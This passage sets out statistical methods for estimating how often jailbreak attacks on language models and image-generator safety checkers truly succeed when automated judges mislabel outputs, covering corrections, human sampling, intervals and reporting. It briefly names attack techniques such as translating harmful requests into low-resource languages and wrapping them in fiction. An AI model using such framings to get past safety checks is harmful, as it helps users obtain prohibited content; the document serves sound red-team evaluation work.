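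Language models have an equivalent of the bypass rate. One common test counts a reply as a successful attack if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues compared this test with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each reply was. Translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by the phrase test, but 2.7% by the model's scores. Of the eight attacks in the study, this one ranked first by the phrase test and last by the model's scores. When the researchers read 50 of the replies, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

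These results apply most directly to attacks that reword prompts for image generators, and less to faint perturbations of finished images.

### When the judge misses successes

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one judge may also have missed an effective attack. DeepInception, which wraps a harmful request in a science-fiction story, scored 0 out of 150 with a trained classifier and 56 out of 150 (37.3%) with the scoring model. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was more accurate, but a researcher using only the classifier would have reported that the attack never succeeded.

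Image judges can err in the same way. Suppose a safety checker releases 200 of 400 attempts, 150 of the released images are prohibited, and the multi-headed classifier is the judge. At the rates found in Jin and colleagues' test (53.5% sensitivity and 4.2% false positives), the classifier would flag about 80 of the 150 prohibited images and 2 of the other 50. The study would report a success rate of 21% when the true rate is 37.5%.

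Whether a judge overstates or understates success depends on how many of the released images are truly prohibited. If $s$ is its sensitivity and $f$ its false positive rate, misses and false alarms cancel out when the prohibited share of released images is

$$q^* = \frac{f}{f + (1 - s)}$$

With its measured error rates, GPT-4o would report the correct attack success rate only if about 18% of the released images were prohibited. It would overstate the success of attacks below that rate and understate the success of those above it. If 5% of the images were prohibited, GPT-4o would flag about 7%, and if 80% were prohibited, it would flag about 70%. If perturbations also make it miss more prohibited images, it will understate the strongest attacks even more, and a developer who relies on it will underestimate how much prohibited content gets past the safety checker.

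## How to estimate the true success rate from imperfect labels

Evaluators who know how often a judge errs can use the share of images it flags to estimate the share that are truly prohibited. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common the disease is, and gives the adjustment now called the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

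### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let $q$ be the share of released images that are truly prohibited and $p$ the share that the judge flags. The judge has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$. The images it flags are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

$$p = s\,q + (1-c)(1-q)$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Multiplying $q$ by the bypass rate then gives the attack success rate.

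Suppose a judge flags 15% of the released images. The first two rows below use error rates that Jin and colleagues measured on unperturbed images. The last row assumes that a perturbation cuts Q16's sensitivity to 20% and doesn't change its false positive rate.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False positive rate | $s + c - 1$ | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 0.835 | 14.5% |
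| Q16 on ordinary images | 41.0% | 6.35% | 0.346 | 25% |
| Q16 on perturbed images (assumed) | 20.0% | 6.35% | 0.137 | 63% |

If the perturbation had this effect on Q16, an evaluator who used the benchmark's error rates would report a success rate of 25% when the true rate was 63%, and nothing in the calculation would look wrong. Evaluators therefore have to measure the judge's error rates on perturbed images from the attack they are studying.

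Badly wrong error rates sometimes produce an impossible estimate. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, warns that estimates below 0% or above 100% are inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. With Q16's ordinary error rates, the estimate is −4% if Q16 flags 5% of images and 112% if it flags 45%. Chance can also produce such estimates in a small sample.

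The denominator, $s + c - 1$, measures how well the judge separates prohibited images from acceptable ones. At 0, the judge flags both equally often and no correction is possible. At 0.137, each extra percentage point of flagged images raises the estimate by 7.3 points, so small errors in the inputs matter a great deal. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

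$$\text{Var}(\hat q) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-q)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + q^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images the judge labels, $m_0$ is the number of acceptable images on which people measured its specificity, and $m_1$ is the number of prohibited images on which they measured its sensitivity. With $n = 2{,}000$ and $m_0 = m_1 = 100$, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 14.5% runs from about 10% to 19%. The interval for the weakened Q16 runs from about 23% to 100%, which is too wide to be useful.

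With a judge that weak, evaluators would do better to ignore it and have people label a random sample. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited judge labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to do better. Even at 90%, it does better only when the true share lies between 17% and 83%.

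### Error rates from a different attack

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every attack would save a lot of human labelling. This works if those rates are the same for each attack, even if the attacks differ in how many prohibited images they produce. It doesn't work for attacks that blur images or exploit a shared encoder, because they change the error rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one set of error rates across models can make an estimate worse. In its example, LLM judges graded two language models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers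 from its wrong ones ($s + c - 1$ was 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38). Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the interval to more than 100 points.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case where two equally vulnerable systems appear to have attack success rates of 46% and 60%, only because the same judge errs at different rates on their outputs. The paper warns that this problem can also affect comparisons between attacks on the same system.

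### Adding a small human sample

If people have to label some of the attack's own images anyway, evaluators can use those labels to correct the judge's average directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for combining a small set of reliable labels with many machine predictions, without assumptions about how the machine works.

Suppose an attack produces 2,000 released images and a judge flags 300 of them. The evaluators draw 150 flagged and 150 unflagged images at random, and people label all 300:

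| Judge's verdict | Released images | Labelled by people | Found prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 (15%) | 150 | 120 (80%) |
| Unflagged | 1,700 (85%) | 150 | 9 (6%) |

People found 129 prohibited images among the 300, or 43%, but that figure is far too high for the whole set. Flagged images make up half of the sample and only 15% of the released images. Weighting each group (or stratum) by its true size gives

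$$0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.06 = 0.171$$

or 17.1%. Prediction-powered inference starts instead from the judge's average and subtracts its mean error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula that amounts to

$$\hat q = p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (J_k - H_k)$$

where $p$ is again the share that the judge flags and $m$ is the number of images with both kinds of label. For image $k$, $J_k$ is the judge's label (1 for flagged) and $H_k$ is the human label (1 for prohibited). The formula assumes that people label a simple random sample, so in this example the errors need the same weights as the images. False alarms add $0.15 \times 0.20$, or 3.0 points, to the judge's average, and misses take away $0.85 \times 0.06$, or 5.1 points. The mean error is −2.1 points, and subtracting it from 15% again gives 17.1%.

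The 95% interval is about 14% to 21%. Without a judge, people would have to label about 430 randomly chosen images to match that precision. Each prohibited image found in the unflagged sample raises the estimate by 0.57 points, compared with 0.1 points for each one in the flagged sample, so most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged images. Splitting the same 300 labels into 70 flagged and 230 unflagged images would narrow the interval from ±3.6 points to ±3.2.

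Evaluators can also stratify by category or attack. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found that stratifying gave considerably narrower intervals when the accuracy of the judge or of the tested model varied between groups. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses a model to guide which cases people label. Evaluators who do this need to record each image's chance of selection so they can weight the labels correctly.

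A poor judge can make the basic formula less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing a weight $\lambda$ for the judge's labels, where $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge and $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even with a biased judge. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ at least put the right model ahead, though it overestimated the lead (14.9 points).

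Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference gives narrower intervals than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference fails if the human-labelled cases contain a different share of positives from the cases under study, whereas Rogan–Gladen still works as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. This matters when evaluators reuse old labels. In an attack study, however, the perturbation may change the judge's error rates, so evaluators should label a random sample of each attack's released images. Prediction-powered inference is then the better choice. Both methods treat the human labels as the truth, so errors in those labels can bias the estimate.

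### A check on 600 jailbreak attempts

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) documented a check of this kind unusually well, though on text. They tested whether attacks could make leading language models help with weapons or cyberattacks. An automated judge scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and counted the attack as a success only if all three scores passed their thresholds.

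Five team members labelled 600 attempts. A second person also labelled 120 of these, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.80). Measured against the original labels, the judge had a false positive rate of 2.9% and a false negative rate of 28.5%. The team then relabelled the 84 attempts on which the judge and the human label disagreed, without showing reviewers either verdict. This changed 18 labels, which lowered the false positive rate to 2.3% (8 of 354) and the false negative rate to 23.6% (58 of 246).

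Relabelling only the disagreements can only make the judge look more accurate, since every changed label then matches the judge's verdict. Where the judge and the original label were both wrong, the label stays wrong. Also relabelling a random sample of the agreements would have shown how often this happened.

Of the 600 attempts, 400 came from two models that were fairly easy to attack, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their final labels were:

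| | People: success | People: no success |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 188 | 6 |
| Judge: no success | 58 | 148 |

If the team had checked only the 194 attempts that the judge flagged, people would have confirmed 97% of them, and the judge would have seemed almost perfect. The 58 successes it missed are all among the attempts it did not flag. The human check in *JailbreakDiffBench* had this gap, and medical studies often do too. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually confirm the diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test.

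Some researchers correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did this for attacks on language models, and the attack with the highest reported rate in one comparison had the lowest after correction. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the positives the judge missed. In the 400 attempts above, the judge flagged 48.5%. Multiplying by precision lowers the estimate to 47%, further from the true share of 61.5%.

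Evaluators also have to divide by sensitivity to account for the successes that the judge missed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 replies. Three general-purpose models had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their sensitivity ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. For the model with the lowest sensitivity, correcting only for precision would leave out 94% of the successes.

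The leaderboard's 23.6% also needs careful interpretation, because the team chose the 400 attempts to contain about as many flagged as unflagged ones. If the judge had flagged only 20% of all attempts on these two models, weighting the two rows to match would give a true success rate of 42% and a false negative rate of 54%. Putting the published error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a success rate of only 24%. The other 200 attempts, a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, contained no true successes after relabelling, so they can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses successes on those models.

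The judge's misses affect the leaderboard's main result, which counts attacks that work on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes evenly across attacks, an attack that worked every time would score only 76%, and one that worked 95% of the time would not be counted. The misses are probably less even than that, because the team still found ten attacks on Grok 4.3 that met the 75% threshold in biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted working attacks.

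### Intervals for small studies

Even perfect labels leave uncertainty when a study is small. A common choice for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent cases is the Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues also use:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. *MMA-Diffusion*'s human-verified rate of 88.5% probably represents 54 of 61 inputs, which gives an interval of 78% to 94%. Its 20% against Q16, probably 11 of 55, has an interval of 12% to 32%. The two intervals are far apart, so the attack clearly did worse against Q16. A rival attack that scored 82% on another 60 inputs might be just as good as one that scored 88.5%.

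If half of the sampled images are prohibited, the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 62% with 60 images, from 44% to 56% with 300, and from 47% to 53% with 1,000. Halving the width takes about four times as many images. A study with no successes in $n$ attempts should still report an upper limit on the success rate, which is roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For example, an attack that failed on all 60 inputs could still succeed about 5% of the time.

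These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for raters who misread the policy or researchers who picked the images by hand.

### Several images from one input

A study that generates four images from each of 61 inputs has 244 images, but not 244 independent results. Some inputs work nearly every time and others hardly ever. If $k$ is the number of images per input and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same input, the variance grows by a factor of

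$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With four images and a correlation of 0.6, that factor is 2.8, so the 244 images provide as much information as about 87 independent ones. For a success rate near 79%, the interval is then about 8.6 percentage points either side, compared with 5.1 if all 244 were independent. Extra raters don't solve this either, because having six people rate 61 images reduces the labelling errors but doesn't increase the number of images.

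The simplest remedy is to average the results for each input and calculate the interval from those averages. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues averaged three replies per prompt in their paired experiments. Evaluators can also use a bootstrap, which draws inputs at random with replacement, keeps all the images from each and recalculates the rate. This is repeated thousands of times. When attackers write ten versions of one request, the bootstrap should draw whole requests, each with all its versions.

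If a study counts an input as a success when any of its four images succeeds, it needs the judge's error rates for groups of four images, because each image is another chance for a false alarm. The safest approach is to have people label all four images for a random sample of inputs.

### Any, majority or all

Researchers who use several judges need a rule for combining their verdicts. The table shows what happens with three judges that each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, if their errors are independent:

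| Rule for counting an image as prohibited | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Reported when 15% are prohibited | Reported when 80% are prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% | 27.0% | 82.2% |
| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 71.8% |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 0.01% | 7.7% | 41.0% |

Counting an image as a success if any of the three judges flags it overstates the success rate unless nearly all the images are prohibited. Requiring all three to flag it almost always understates the rate. Majority vote comes closest when few images are prohibited, but it misses many prohibited images when most are. Real judges share errors, which brings the three estimates closer together. If the judges always made the same mistakes, the estimates would be identical.

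The leaderboard's judge had to give three passing scores, and its error rates fit this pattern, with few false positives and many misses. *The Great Pretender* (2026) applies a similar rule to one judge, asking it about the same reply several times and counting a success only if every answer is "harmful". This filters out verdicts that vary at random, but not consistent errors, such as always mistaking red paint for blood.

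Ties arise when the number of judges is even, when one refuses to answer or when the scale has more than two grades. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had three models grade replies from 0 (refusal) to 3 (full compliance), took the majority grade and used the lowest grade to break ties. The judges were unanimous on 84.3% of 3,975 replies. On another 8.4%, they disagreed about whether the reply deserved a 3, so the choice of rule could change the success rate per reply by at most 8.4 percentage points.

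The success rate that Azulay and colleagues report could be too high, although they call it a strict lower bound. Taking the lowest grade reduces the rate, but two judges can still both raise a false alarm on the same reply. The team counted a request as a success if any of five replies earned a 3, so one such shared error is enough to make a failed request count as a success.

Whichever rule researchers choose, they can treat the combined verdict as if it came from a single judge and correct it using a sample of human labels. The direction of the original error then matters much less.

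### What a paper has to report

Readers can recompute a success rate if the paper gives the counts behind it. Suppose the 2,000 released images in the earlier example came from 4,000 attempts. Together with the table of flagged and unflagged images, this gives a bypass rate of 50%, an attack success rate of 8.6%, and a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 96%. A paper should therefore report:

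- the number of attempts, distinct inputs and images per input, and how many images the safety checker released;
- the number of tries allowed and the rule for stopping;
- the exact version of each judge, its instructions and threshold, how the researchers counted refusals, and the rule for combining verdicts;
- how many images the judge flagged and passed, how many of each people labelled, and how many of those they found prohibited, separately for each attack and perturbation budget;
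- how the researchers chose the images for human labelling, what policy the raters applied and how the researchers settled disagreements;
- the confidence interval, the method behind it and whether it treats images or inputs as independent.

Fiedler adds that authors should weaken their claims when the judge is poor, instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.

Printed counts also let readers catch mistakes. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models, reports a success rate of 70.6% and corrects it for a false positive rate of 12% and a false negative rate of 15%. It gives the corrected rate as 70%, with a range of 68% to 73%. But the same inputs give

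$$\frac{0.706 - 0.12}{1 - 0.12 - 0.15} = 0.80$$

In the paper's table of judge and human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless replies, a false positive rate of 9.6%, not 12%. Correcting the success rate with the table's error rates gives 81%.
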